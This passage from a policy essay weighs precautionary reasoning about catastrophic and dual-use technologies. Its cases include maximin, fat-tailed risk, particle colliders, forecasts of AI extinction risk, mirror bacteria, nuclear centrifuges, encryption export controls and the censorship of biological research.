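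### Strict rules carry risks too

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that strong versions of the precautionary principle are incoherent. A government that refuses to license a reactor may end up burning more coal, and coal smoke kills people. The reactor could also harm people's health, and having neither could cause blackouts that do the same. A rule against anything that might cause harm would therefore forbid all three options, as well as the regulation itself. Sunstein thought people overlook this because they concentrate on some dangers, especially new ones, and ignore the dangers of doing without a technology.

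In July 2026, for example, the American government announced an end to federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", experiments that make a microbe more harmful. The American Society for Microbiology replied that stopping the work would make it harder to respond to future outbreaks. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* quotes the society's chief strategy officer, who said the country should invest in safer facilities and training "rather than taking the risk of prohibiting research". The Wingspread statement is of little use here because it counts against both the experiments, which could start a pandemic, and the ban, which could leave doctors less prepared for one.

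In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015), Daniel Steel argued that a version of the principle is usable as long as the remedy it recommends passes the same test as the activity it restricts. No remedy passes if any threat at all counts as harm, but most pass if only a catastrophe counts, because banning one kind of experiment or one model of oven rarely leads to a catastrophe.

Proportionality is the other part of the reply. A European Commission document of 2 February 2000, which Ballotpedia's *Precautionary principle* presents alongside Rio and Wingspread, let officials act before the science was settled. But they had to keep their measures in proportion to the protection they wanted, consider the costs and benefits of acting and of not acting, and revisit the measures as evidence came in. This is sensible, but it gives up much of what made the Wingspread version distinctive,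 because an official once again needs at least a rough idea of the odds to weigh costs and benefits.

### Maximin

Sunstein accepted some forms of precaution. In *Worst-Case Scenarios* (2007) and several articles, he proposed a catastrophic harm precautionary principle. In its mild form, officials only take the expected loss from unlikely catastrophes seriously, since people tend to neglect dangers they have never seen. A stronger form adds a margin of safety, much as a homeowner pays more for fire insurance than the average loss from fire. Where officials can't estimate the odds at all, he would let them consider maximin, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. They would still have to consider the precaution's cost and any new dangers it creates.

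Suppose a government has three options for a new technology that may or may not be dangerous.

| Option | If harmless | If dangerous | Worst outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release it freely | +100 | −10,000 | −10,000 |
| License it | +80 | −1,000 | −1,000 |
| Never build it | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Maximin selects never building the technology, and it doesn't require knowing how likely the danger is. But the benefits don't affect the choice either, so it would be the same if the 100 and the 80 were 100 million and 80 million.

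The economist John Harsanyi gave the standard counterexample to maximin in 1975. A New Yorker has two job offers, a dull and badly paid one at home and a much better one in Chicago that he would have to fly to take. Because the plane might crash, maximin requires him to take the dull job. Anyone who followed this rule would hardly leave the house, and even staying home carries some risk, since the house might burn down.

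The philosopher Stephen Gardiner agreed that maximin is usually a bad rule. In "A Core Precautionary Principle" (2006), he argued that it is nonetheless reasonable when several conditions hold together. He took them from John Rawls, who had used maximin in his theory of justice:

- The people choosing have no reliable odds, or good reason to distrust the odds they have.
- They care relatively little about gains above what the cautious option guarantees.
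- The other options have outcomes that they cannot accept.

Gardiner added that only realistic outcomes count. Harsanyi's New Yorker fails the test on two counts, because he knows flying is very safe and cares a lot about the better job.

Many economists doubt that anyone is ever without odds. They argue that the bets an official would take on a technology reveal a probability, however vague it feels to her, and that once she has one, choosing by maximin amounts to acting as if the worst case were certain. This argument has some force, but two equally well-informed officials may reveal probabilities a hundred times apart, and a government that restricts people's freedom needs a better reason for picking one of them than the official's temperament.

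In practice, the condition about gains may limit maximin the most. People care a great deal about new drugs and cheap energy. In Jones's model, they would accept a substantial risk of extinction for an AI that made them richer and lengthened their lives. They may be wrong to accept it, but they can hardly be indifferent to the gains. Gardiner's argument applies best to technologies that offer little people can't get more safely.

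The condition about unacceptable outcomes can also count against a ban. Suppose the technology in the table would have protected people from a natural pandemic, so that the worst outcome of never building it is −1,500. Maximin then selects the licence. Maximin also gives no simple answer on nuclear power, because refusing reactors may mean more climate change.

Officials who want to use odds can often work with a rough estimate. With the table's original figures, free release gives the best average result if the chance of danger is below about 0.2 per cent, the licence is best from there up to about 7.4 per cent, and never building is best above that. An official who believes only that the chance is between 0.5 and 5 per cent can still choose the licence.

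### Fat tails

The economist Martin Weitzman argued in a 2009 paper on climate change that catastrophes matter more when their odds are unknown, even to people who judge risks by their average outcome.

His argument starts from the fact that people with few observations can't be sure how widely outcomes vary. Suppose a quantity follows a bell curve, and forecasters know its average and its standard deviation, the usual measure of spread. The chance of a value more than ten standard deviations above the average is about 1 in 10²³, which is small enough to ignore. If they know the average but have to estimate the standard deviation from three observations, the chance of a value more than ten estimated standard deviations above the average is about 1 in 900, because the estimate may be far too low. The distribution now has a fat tail, meaning that the probability of extreme values falls only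 slowly as they get more extreme.

Extreme losses also matter more to people who have little left. Under a common assumption about risk aversion, which Jones used in his more cautious case, each halving of consumption makes an extra unit of it four times as valuable. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that a catastrophe halves consumption, and each further halving is a tenth as likely as the one before. The expected value of a guaranteed extra unit in these disasters is its value at each level multiplied by the probability of that level, added together. The sum is 4 × 0.01 + 16 × 0.001 and so on, or about 0.07.

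If each further halving is half as likely as the one before, the terms of the series are 0.04, 0.08, 0.16 and so on, doubling each time, so the sum has no limit. With a fat tail like the one in the three-observation example, each further halving eventually becomes almost as likely as the one before, and the sum again has no limit. People should then be willing to give up nearly everything today for a little more security in the future. Weitzman called his general result the "dismal theorem".

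A finance ministry can't use an infinite answer, so someone has to assume a floor below which consumption can't fall. In the half-as-likely example, the guaranteed unit is worth about 42 of today's units if the floor is about a thousandth of today's consumption, and about 42,000 if it is about a millionth. No evidence could establish which floor is right, and Weitzman's main complaint was that ordinary cost-benefit studies hide choices like this one.

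The climate economist William Nordhaus replied in 2011 that the theorem holds only if the tail is very fat, people are extremely averse to ruin, and society cannot learn and change course in time. He also objected that people this averse to ruin would pay almost all they had to remove even a minuscule chance of losing everything, which nobody does.

Nordhaus is right that the infinity comes from the assumptions. Weitzman still has a good point about how to study such risks, because an analyst who considers only the most likely outcome may miss most of the expected harm. The condition about learning also distinguishes fairly well between technologies, since an operator can shut down a reactor that turns out to be worse than expected, but nobody can recall a microbe that has spread.

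### Imagined disasters

A careless version of the catastrophe principle, one that lets a large enough loss outweigh any probability, would forbid even internet-connected toaster ovens. Hackers might take over millions of them and switch them on together, which might make the electricity grid fail. A nuclear power might then mistake the blackout for an attack and retaliate, which could end civilisation. This scenario is far-fetched, but every step is possible.

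Manson compared this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a slim chance of eternal happiness is reason enough to believe in God. A familiar reply to Pascal is that there are many possible gods, with conflicting demands. Imagined disasters can likewise support conflicting policies. For example, banning the oven might start a trade war that turns nuclear, so the same reasoning also counts against the ban.

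Gardiner's requirement that outcomes be realistic is meant to rule such stories out, and American research policy now has a similar requirement. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the source of the ban that the microbiologists criticised, covers outcomes that experts would expect with "a non-trivial likelihood". Experts needn't be confident that an outcome will occur, but the definition excludes results that are "technically possible, but highly unlikely". Research with a substantial risk of a listed outcome, such as making a pathogen spread more easily, gets no federal money if the consequences for society could be serious. Research that only might lead to such an outcome goes to an independent board, which can recommend it for funding.

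Maximin is meant for people who do not know the odds, yet a plausibility threshold seems to require some knowledge of them. The best reply is that people can often judge whether a mechanism is plausible without assigning it a probability. They can ask whether each step follows from known science and whether anything has already shown that a step fails. A threshold has another weakness if officials apply it to one project at a time, because a thousand projects that each fall just below it may together be quite dangerous.

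Particle colliders are a good test of precaution because critics feared they might destroy the Earth. They raised this concern before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened near New York in 2000, and again before the Large Hadron Collider started up near Geneva in 2008. They thought collisions might produce a tiny black hole or a "strangelet", a hypothetical particle that would turn ordinary matter into more of itself.

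Physicists answered that cosmic rays have been striking the Earth for billions of years with more energy than the machines can produce. A 2008 review for CERN, the laboratory that runs the Geneva collider, estimated that cosmic rays had already produced the equivalent of about 100,000 of the collider's experimental programmes on Earth. This argument was incomplete, because a black hole from a cosmic ray would fly straight through the Earth, while one from a collider might be slow enough to stay. Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano therefore looked at white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop the fast black holes and still exist despite being struck by cosmic rays.

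Some earlier reassurance was weaker than it sounded. In 2004 the physicist Adrian Kent noted that one published limit for the New York machine, a chance of disaster below 2 in 100 million, still allowed up to 120 expected deaths. Toby Ord and two colleagues added in 2010 that a safety argument may be mistaken. If there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and a 1-in-a-million chance of disaster if it is, the overall risk is at least one in a billion, however low the argument's own estimate.

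Even so, the colliders pass Gardiner's test, since several independent lines of evidence leave no realistic way for the disaster to happen. They would fail the Sierra Club's test because it demands strict proof that a new experiment is harmless. Nobody can prove that of any new experiment, so the rule would have stopped this one for no good reason.

### Narayanan and Kapoor against Tokson

No evidence comparable to that from cosmic rays exists for the risks of advanced AI. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should leave estimates of extinction risk out of policy. They argue that a forecaster can justify a probability with past frequencies, a theory or a record of good judgement, and that none of these works for extinction risk from AI.

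Past frequencies can't supply the odds because there is no suitable set of earlier cases. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the pseudonymous blogger titotal makes the same point about counting deaths caused by AI. Extrapolating from the few so far would probably give a very low chance of extinction, but that estimate would describe current systems, not the future ones that people worry about. Narayanan and Kapoor think theory can't supply the odds either, because the unknowns concern technical progress and governance, which nobody has equations for.

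That leaves judgement, and experts disagree. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 per cent, while the median expert forecaster put it at 0.38 per cent. A quarter of the AI experts said 12 per cent or more, and a quarter of the forecasters gave figures close to zero. Participants debated for months and could earn money for persuading others, but few changed their minds.

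Forecasters' track records can't show who is right. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always knows the true odds and another who gives the same forecasts but never goes below 1 per cent. Under one common scoring rule, it would take about 100 million forecasts to show with 95 per cent confidence which forecaster was better, and under another about a trillion. Someone who habitually exaggerates very small risks can therefore keep an excellent record. Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that forecasts are biased upwards, because people who fear AI are more likely to take up forecasting it.

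Their conclusion rests on both statistics and a principle about government. They write that the state should not restrict freedom on the basis of "controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject". They want governments to avoid restricting AI development and to adopt policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible.

In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, the law professor Tokson (2024) replies that this principle would undo much of existing law. He argues that governments have acted on pandemics, climate change and genetic modification without exact odds, although he accepts that the uncertainty about AI is greater. When a technology carries a "nontrivial risk of catastrophic harm", he would use maximin, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. He also thinks people can estimate AI risk by breaking it into parts: whether anyone builds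 an AI more capable than humans, whether its goals conflict with human goals, and whether it then wipes humans out. Each part has precedents, such as machines that beat people at chess, software that misbehaves and species that humans have driven extinct.

The history of regulation supports Tokson's view, but the method of parts is less convincing. If the probability of each of the three parts might be anywhere from 10 to 90 per cent, their product could be anywhere from 0.1 to 73 per cent. He also says that a majority of AI experts put the chance of extinction, or something equally bad, at 10 per cent or more. In the large 2023 survey he seems to mean, the share was between 38 and 51 per cent, depending on the question's wording.

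Tokson's use of maximin conflicts with Gardiner's condition about gains, because the possible benefits of AI are enormous. Followed strictly, the rule would prohibit ever building the most dangerous systems. Tokson instead praises a much milder California bill, later vetoed by the governor, that set basic safety requirements for the developers of those systems. He also accepts that governments might decline to regulate if they judged AI's benefits to be larger than its harms, so in practice he is weighing rough odds.

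For a mild measure like that, rough odds may be enough. With the invented figures in the table, the licence is the best option at both tournament medians, even though the medians differ by a factor of eight. Never building the technology would be best at the AI experts' 12 per cent, and free release would be best at a figure near zero. So the disagreement between forecasters is a much better argument against a ban or free release than against a moderate precaution.

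Narayanan and Kapoor say that restrictions are likely to increase the risk, which goes further than their own argument allows. As a reader commented under the essay, someone who thinks the odds are unknowable can't be confident about that either. Separately, Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden on those who want restrictions because restrictions take away people's freedom. This is the presumption of free innovation again, and no forecast could prove or refute it.

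### Mirror bacteria

Mirror life, which does not yet exist, is the case that best fits Gardiner's conditions. Many of the molecules in living things could come in two forms that mirror each other like a pair of gloves. All known life builds its DNA from right-handed sugars and its proteins from left-handed amino acids. Chemists can already make some of the opposite forms, and a cell made entirely of them would be mirror life. According to *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (2026), by Kalra, Nicotra and colleagues, scientists might be able to create such a cell in the next ten to 30 years.

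Biologists used to find the prospect of mirror life exciting. *From mRNA stabilisation to mirror life* recalls that George Church and Ed Regis, in their book *Regenesis*, thought it could be a sealed-off system for experiments and industry, because it wouldn't interact with ordinary life or catch ordinary infections. In December 2024 an international group of scientists argued in the journal *Science* that this separateness made mirror life dangerous. Immune systems and the viruses that prey on bacteria recognise microbes largely by the shapes of their molecules, so mirror bacteria might escape both.

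Mirror bacteria could also find enough to eat. *Microbial Primer*, an introduction to the subject, argues that human and animal bodies contain plenty of nutrients that have no handedness. Without an effective immune response, even a mirror bacterium that made no toxins could keep growing until it killed its host. Some bacteria live on simple chemicals such as carbon dioxide, so mirror versions could survive outdoors as well. The primer concludes that neither high-security laboratories nor possible treatments would make the risk acceptable.

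In The Scientist's *Mirror Bacteria Research Poses Significant Risks, Dozens of Scientists Warn*, some of the scientists who gave the warning describe themselves as passionate defenders of free research. But they write that "every rule has exceptions, and this is one of them", and argue that work towards mirror life should stop unless compelling evidence shows that the risks are acceptable. They place the burden of proof where Wingspread does, but for one organism rather than for every activity.

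David Perrin, a biochemist at the University of British Columbia, disputes the danger of mirror organisms. He told BBC Science Focus (*Mirror life is a very, very bad idea*) that there isn't strong evidence they would evade the immune system. Short chains of mirror amino acids have provoked strong immune responses in some animal studies. He says that several common antibiotics don't depend on handedness, and that chemists could fairly easily make mirror versions of others. He expects mirror organisms to be much less of a threat than drug-resistant germs.

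Perrin may be right, but his objections don't make the disaster unrealistic the way the cosmic-ray evidence does for colliders. An antibiotic that works in a patient would do little for forests or wild animals. Nobody has reliable odds. *Circularly polarized luminescence as a contingency assay for ‘mirror life’ bio-hazards* reports that a British government meeting of experts concluded that many of the risks of mirror life will stay unknown "unless it comes into being". The worst outcome would be irreversible harm to much of the living world.

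The benefits lost by not creating mirror bacteria look small, and this is their biggest difference from AI. Mirror molecules could make longer-lasting drugs, but chemists can produce them without a living mirror cell. Sebastian Oehm, who co-founded a company that works on mirror proteins, told BBC Science Focus that the molecules are "very useful and not very dangerous", while the bacteria are "not very useful, but very dangerous". Scientists can also learn more without taking the risk. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, is among the organisations offering grants to study how immune systems and antibiotics interact with mirror molecules, on condition that nobody makes anything close to a mirror bacterium.

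In *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) explain why the usual approach of watching a technology and adjusting the rules would probably fail. There are few reliable early warning signs, and containment might become impossible as soon as the first experiment succeeds. They want the United States to commit publicly to never making mirror life and to work with other scientific powers, especially China, so that nobody else does.

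Governments and funders have moved quickly on mirror organisms, although the danger is at least a decade away. Germany's biological safety commission endorsed the scientists' recommendations in September 2025. UNESCO's bioethics committee has recommended a precautionary global moratorium on creating mirror cells, and the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and Renaissance Philanthropy have said they won't fund work to create mirror organisms, according to the news site ECOticias. Under the U.S. Government policy of July 2026, creating mirror organisms counts as dangerous gain-of-function research, so it can't receive federal funding.

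That policy doesn't forbid private work. An institution that receives federal life-science funds must report any such research it funds from other sources, and the government strongly encourages it to stop, but a full ban would need a new law. The policy also leaves open how close to a mirror cell researchers may go. The main dispute is about the mirror ribosome, a mirror-image version of the machinery that assembles proteins in every cell. Some scientists want one because it would make mirror drugs easier to manufacture. Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, would rather nobody built it, though he could accept it if no one ever put it into a cell. Oehm wants to draw the line well short of the organism, so that breaking the rule wouldn't lead straight to disaster.

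## Misuse, proliferation and the security argument

The arguments about outsiders, irreversible loss and unknown odds would hold even if nobody meant any harm, but some controls make sense only because a few people do. Officials restrict exports of machine tools, for example, because they worry about what the buyer will make. That worry can justify very tight rules, and it extends to things that safety inspectors would not examine, such as the text of a scientific paper.

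### What counts as dual use

The term "dual use" comes from export law. Hähnel (2024), in *Conceptualizing dual use*, compares four definitions and finds the European Union's the most precise. That definition covers goods, software and technology that can serve "both civil and military purposes", including anything that could help someone make nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or the means of delivering them.

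In research ethics, "dual use" means having both good and bad uses. Harris cites a 2004 US National Academy of Sciences report on technologies that biologists can use for "human betterment" and terrorists can misuse. Some researchers also include work that might do harm by accident, which blurs the line between misuse and ordinary safety.

The civil-military and good-bad senses of "dual-use" often conflict. Radar for a friendly navy is military, but its makers would call that use good, and a murderer's use of a laboratory poison is bad but not military. An export official mainly needs to know who will receive an item and what they will do with it, while an ethics committee has to decide whether a use would be wrong, which is much more open to dispute.

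Either definition, read loosely, covers almost everything. An army kitchen can use a toaster, and an arsonist could start a fire with one. Diffie and Landau (2005) point out in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* that armies also need vehicles, clothing and copying machines, and that little international trade would survive if governments blocked everything that might help an unfriendly army. Hähnel similarly argues that, in ethics, virtually any object is dual-use if the user's intention is all that matters.

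*An Expected-Value Approach to the Dual-Use Problem*, by the philosopher Thomas Douglas, defines the problem more carefully. A dual-use problem arises when someone has to choose between options that affect whether a piece of knowledge or technology is available, people could use it well or badly, and any option that makes the good use more likely also makes the bad use more likely. It must also be unclear which option is right, all things considered. Toasters probably meet every condition except the last, because the risk of arson is clearly not a good enough reason to stop selling them.

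Douglas's definition excludes toasters but doesn't explain what makes other cases hard. Most people who use the term "dual-use" mean that a technology can be used to cause serious, deliberate harm, but cars meet even that threshold, because drivers have killed people by steering into crowds. Calling a technology dual-use is therefore a reason to examine it, but restricting it requires further argument.

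### Four premises

The security argument for controlling a technology in advance has four:

- A few malicious users are enough to do enormous harm.
- Defenders can neither stop the attacks nor absorb the damage.
- The dangerous use depends on a chokepoint, meaning a scarce material, machine or skill that governments can control.
- Control prevents more harm than it costs in lost lawful benefits.

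The security argument for tight regulation does not apply to kitchen knives. A knife attacker can kill several people, but police can catch him and the country can carry on. The threat of prison also deters many would-be attackers. Punishment is much less useful against someone who expects to die in the attack, or after an attack that has killed millions.

Licensing can also be ineffective even when a technology is extremely dangerous. If the ingredients are widely available, a ban on possessing them mostly affects law-abiding people.

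### Bombs from glass and metal

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Nick Bostrom uses alternative history to isolate the premises about malicious users and helpless defenders. In September 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction after reading that Ernest Rutherford had dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from the atom as "moonshine". A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if people could have made one from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery.

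Szilard would have wanted to keep the discovery secret, but he couldn't have persuaded other physicists to stop publishing without telling them why. If the government had closed physics departments, some of the dismissed physicists would have guessed the reason. No government could have collected all the world's glass, metal and batteries. Eventually a fanatic, an extortionist or someone merely curious would have destroyed a city, and others would have followed.

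Bostrom argues that people already vary enough that, in any large population, a few would cause mass destruction even at great cost to themselves. He calls them the "apocalyptic residual". The danger they pose depends on how many people have the means. Suppose one person in ten million would destroy a city if it were easy. If a billion people could do it, about 100 would. If only 10,000 specialists could, there would be about a 1 in 1,000 chance that any of them would.

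That is probably too reassuring about specialists, because people who want a weapon can get the training themselves or recruit someone who has it. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda both tried to get nuclear and biological weapons.

The easier an attack is to carry out, the less damage each one has to do before the total becomes catastrophic. Bostrom compares two weapons that would each take five semi-skilled people a year to make. If the result is one bulky nuclear bomb of a few kilotons, most cities would probably survive. But if it is a germ that can kill billions after a single release, he expects civilisation to last only a few years, since only one team has to succeed. He counts civilisation as devastated if at least 15 per cent of the world's population dies, or if global output falls by more than half for over a decade.

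The danger ends when defenders can affordably keep the attacks from doing unacceptable damage. For nuclear explosions, that point may never come. Bostrom concludes that a general ability to survive such inventions would require constant surveillance of everyone in the world. Without a scarce material to guard, the authorities would have to watch people instead. Many readers will think the drawbacks of this remedy outweigh its benefits, and it would also give whoever ran the system enormous power.

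Bostrom leaves open whether any such invention remains to be discovered. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson (2018) doubts that technology is making mass destruction easier and warns against relying too heavily on governance to prevent it. The thought experiment can't settle that dispute, but it shows that the world's safety from home-made nuclear bombs depends a good deal on physics. Governments can sometimes create a chokepoint where none exists naturally. Bostrom suggests, for example, that a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that laboratories wouldn't need to buy their own synthesis machines.

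### Uranium and centrifuges

Real nuclear weapons are the strongest case for controlling a technology at a chokepoint. Harris's 2016 survey found 15 countries with plants for enriching uranium or separating plutonium, and fewer than ten that supplied such technology and reactors. Building a working bomb and delivering it to a target take a dedicated national programme. When Bostrom wrote, nine states had nuclear weapons, and no terrorist group was believed to have ever had one.

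States have built institutions around this scarcity. The 1970 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons commits most of them not to acquire bombs, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency monitor their civilian nuclear activities. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States helped Russia and other former Soviet republics secure their nuclear material and find peaceful work for weapons scientists.

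Controlling ideas has worked less well. The United States kept its atomic research strictly secret after 1945, but the Soviet Union tested a bomb four years later. Spies helped, although Bostrom says the Soviet programme would have needed at most another year or two without them. According to SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute, American secrecy also did not stop Britain's bomb or the growth of nuclear programmes elsewhere in Europe.

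By 1960, American officials were worried about the gas centrifuge, a machine that separates the kind of uranium used in bombs from the rest. According to the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified records, the Secretary of State and the head of the Atomic Energy Commission tried to get Western European allies to put centrifuge research under secrecy and export controls. In a report also published by the archive, an American contractor judged that even a relatively underdeveloped country could secretly build a small centrifuge plant, though it would need foreign help to do so quickly.

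R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and former State Department adviser, thinks the contractor's judgement has come true. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, Kemp (2014) argues that nearly all states could now make a basic 1960s-design centrifuge without foreign help or controlled imports. He studied 21 centrifuge programmes and interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries. He found that 14 countries had succeeded with minimal staff and equipment, according to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014). The technology hardly changed, while ordinary industry caught up with it in the 1970s and 1980s. A secret centrifuge plant is also very hard to detect.

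The machine tools that first alarmed export officials have also become more affordable. In his preface to Harris's volume, Robert Rosner writes that a well-funded terrorist group could now afford a complete workshop of high-precision, computer-controlled machines.

However, according to *Gas Centrifuges and Nuclear Proliferation*, the main countries of concern over two decades, Pakistan, Iraq, Iran and North Korea, could not make centrifuges on their own and turned to illicit or questionable suppliers abroad. This doesn't quite refute Kemp, because a government in a hurry may buy what it could eventually build. But it does mean that the states governments feared most were buying from abroad, and that interrupting this trade could delay them.

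Kemp would keep some supply controls. They still make it harder to build more advanced centrifuges or take other routes to a bomb, and they add to the difficulties of governments that run research badly, as in Libya and possibly Iraq. His findings concern states, and they do little to show that a terrorist group could succeed, since it has no national research programme and no territory in which to run a plant undisturbed.

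Kemp's study weakens a common argument for the chokepoint, that so few states have the bomb. More than a dozen countries developed centrifuges independently, but many, including Italy and Sweden, never built weapons. In MIT News' *3 Questions*, Kemp credits their restraint mainly to security and economic ties with countries such as the United States, and to international disapproval of nuclear weapons. If he is right, governments should put more effort into weakening states' reasons for wanting a bomb, since they can't rely on denying them the technology.

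### Encryption and biology

Encryption never had a physical bottleneck, because its essential ingredient is mathematics. For much of the twentieth century, almost no one but governments and their armed forces had advanced ciphers. In 1976, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published public-key cryptography, which lets people who have never met exchange secret messages. According to New America, a Washington think tank, three mathematicians at MIT turned the published idea into a working system a year later.

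The National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, wanted legal restraints on cryptography research like those on atomic secrets. An academic committee recommended only that researchers voluntarily show the agency their papers. The government turned to export controls instead. As Diffie and Landau explain, it classed encryption as a munition, so companies needed individually approved export licences that named the product and the actual customer, even for ordinary uses.

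A cipher strong enough for a billion-dollar bank transfer can protect a top-secret message equally well, so strength doesn't separate civil from military encryption the way calibre separates a hunting rifle from artillery. The US government tried to use strength as the dividing line anyway. Under a 1992 deal, it streamlined export approval for products with keys of up to 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possibilities, which a personal computer of the time could work through in about a month. Because each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, the 56-bit standard that federal agencies used at home was about 65,000 times harder to break.

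In 1991 the programmer Philip Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a program for encrypting email and files with keys far longer than the export rules allowed. A federal grand jury investigated for more than a year before dropping the case. MIT Press printed the program's source code as a book, in a typeface that computers could easily scan. The implication was that the Constitution protected a book even if a machine could read it, and the government didn't challenge this.

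In 1993 the White House tried another approach, the Clipper Chip. The chip would give telephone users strong encryption, but two federal agencies would each hold half of every chip's key, and the halves would be combined when investigators had legal authority. Only two of the 320 public comments on the plan were favourable. Senator Patrick Leahy questioned whether it would work against sophisticated criminals, who could use alternatives such as PGP. Few customers adopted the chip.

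Foreign companies were also selling comparable encryption, as the law firm WilmerHale's *New Encryption Export Regulations May Be Changed Again Soon* noted. The government relaxed its export controls in stages. In September 1999 it announced that companies could export encryption of any strength to most customers after a technical review, and it issued the new rules in January 2000, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*. It kept its power to review sales of strong encryption to foreign governments, armies and "nations of concern", according to the Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report*.

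The export controls slowed the spread of encryption but didn't stop it. The typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad and didn't want to build two versions of each product, so it often left strong encryption out of what it sold to Americans too. The burden fell mainly on ordinary users, since anyone with a special reason to hide could get PGP. The security argument also fits encryption poorly, because one malicious user can hide a crime with it but can't destroy a city.

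Biological weapons materials are harder to control than uranium but easier to control than encryption. In 2016 the Australia Group, whose member states coordinate their export controls, listed more than 125 pathogens and toxins and nine categories of equipment. Laboratories in many countries hold them for medicine, farming and research. Harris argues that producing an effective biological weapon and spreading it is still much harder than people generally believe, so skill may be the scarcest ingredient. Restricting skill is a weaker safeguard than restricting uranium, because officials can't lock skill in a vault and better tools may make it less necessary.

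Lists of dangerous organisms also have gaps. In 2017 scientists showed how to synthesise horsepox, a virus that was not on the American list of controlled agents. Critics said the work would make it easier for someone to recreate smallpox.

### What a technology adds

A restriction can't prevent harm that people could do just as easily without the restricted technology. A technology's marginal risk is the danger it adds to what is already possible. Measuring it means comparing the world with the technology to the world without it, which may not be very safe either.

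In a simplified example from Douglas, a scientist is considering an influenza project with a 50 per cent chance of leading to a vaccine that saves 5,000 lives, and a 5 per cent chance of enabling an attack that kills 100,000 people. If neither could happen without her, the project on average saves 2,500 lives and causes 5,000 deaths, so she should drop it.

Someone else may make the same discovery, so Douglas says she should compare the likely results of continuing the project with those of dropping it. Suppose that if she drops it, there is still a 20 per cent chance of the vaccine and a 4 per cent chance of the attack. Continuing then adds 30 percentage points to the chance of the vaccine, saving an expected 1,500 lives, and one point to the chance of the attack, causing an expected 1,000 deaths. On these invented numbers she should go ahead, even though the project is as dangerous as before.

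The reasoning is sound but easy to abuse. Small increases in risk add up across many papers. If ten laboratories each go ahead because each is sure another will, their prediction comes true only because they all acted on it. A government, a funder or an international agreement can sometimes change what all the laboratories do, so the right comparison for a policy is with a world in which the whole group holds back.

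A new technology may also help defenders, so its effect on security depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more. Encryption mostly helped people protect themselves, and online banking and shopping now depend on it. In an essay for Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan, the critics of extinction forecasts, cite automated tools that find flaws in software. These tools have long been far better than any unaided person at some of this work, and anyone, including criminals, can download them. But software makers can use them too, with much better access to their own systems, and the tools have become a standard part of defence.

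Harris is more pessimistic and thinks cyberattacks and biological attacks are generally easier to carry out than to defend against. Victims often can't tell who attacked them, so the threat of retaliation does little to deter attackers. Kapoor and Narayanan agree that defenders sometimes fall behind. In the early years of the internet, 15-year-olds knocked major shopping sites and search engines offline.

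Much depends on how quickly defenders can use what they learn. A software company that discovers a flaw may be able to send out a fix within days, although some customers won't install it. Nobody can update human immune systems that fast. The harm done by a single successful attack also matters. If 100 people attack and the defence stops each with 99 per cent reliability, the chance that at least one gets through is about 63 per cent. A bank can tolerate that risk, but a defence that fails once in a hundred attempts isn't good enough against a germ that could start a pandemic.

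### Controlling knowledge and people

Openness usually helps prevent accidents, because reactor operators and aircraft makers can learn from one another's mistakes. People guarding against misuse have reason to be secretive, since a detailed account of how a safeguard failed may help the next attacker get past it. This secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to tell whether officials have stopped serious plots or merely inconvenienced scientists, because the evidence may be classified.

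Rules to prevent misuse also burden people other than the potential misusers. A reactor owner who has to install a backup pump is reducing a danger from his own plant, but a biologist who has to leave a method out of her paper is restricted because of what a stranger might do with it. Kapoor and Narayanan think a government needs a stronger justification for restricting people who aren't directly responsible for a harm.

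Any licensing system restricts people who have done nothing wrong, including careful reactor owners, because officials don't know beforehand who will cause trouble. That is a good reason to keep such controls narrow, but innocent people can't be wholly exempt from them, because if one misuse could kill millions, waiting to punish the guilty person would protect almost nobody.

American policy long let scientists and journals make most decisions about publishing dangerous biology. In 2005 a team reconstructed the 1918 influenza virus. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the government, unanimously agreed that *Science* should publish the work. Its editor, Donald Kennedy, said he would have published it even if the board had voted no. In 2011 the board recommended leaving key details out of papers on bird flu experiments by Fouchier's team and another group, then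 reversed itself the next year after the papers were revised. It had no power to enforce either recommendation.

Evans, Selgelid and Simpson argue in *Reconciling Regulation with Scientific Autonomy in Dual-use Research* (2022) that this arrangement gives scientists too much discretion, because researchers' careers depend on publishing and researchers may lack the security expertise or classified information to judge what an enemy could do. If catastrophic misuse is a real possibility, they would let a government restrict the information to those who need it to develop protection.

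Another objection to censoring research is that regulators get more blame for an attack than credit for a cure that comes years later, so they will tend to exaggerate dangers and undervalue benefits. Researchers who can't predict what officials will object to may avoid harmless subjects as well as dangerous ones. Governments have also suppressed research because it was politically awkward. In 2003 officials at the US Environmental Protection Agency tried to hold back data on the human causes of climate change.

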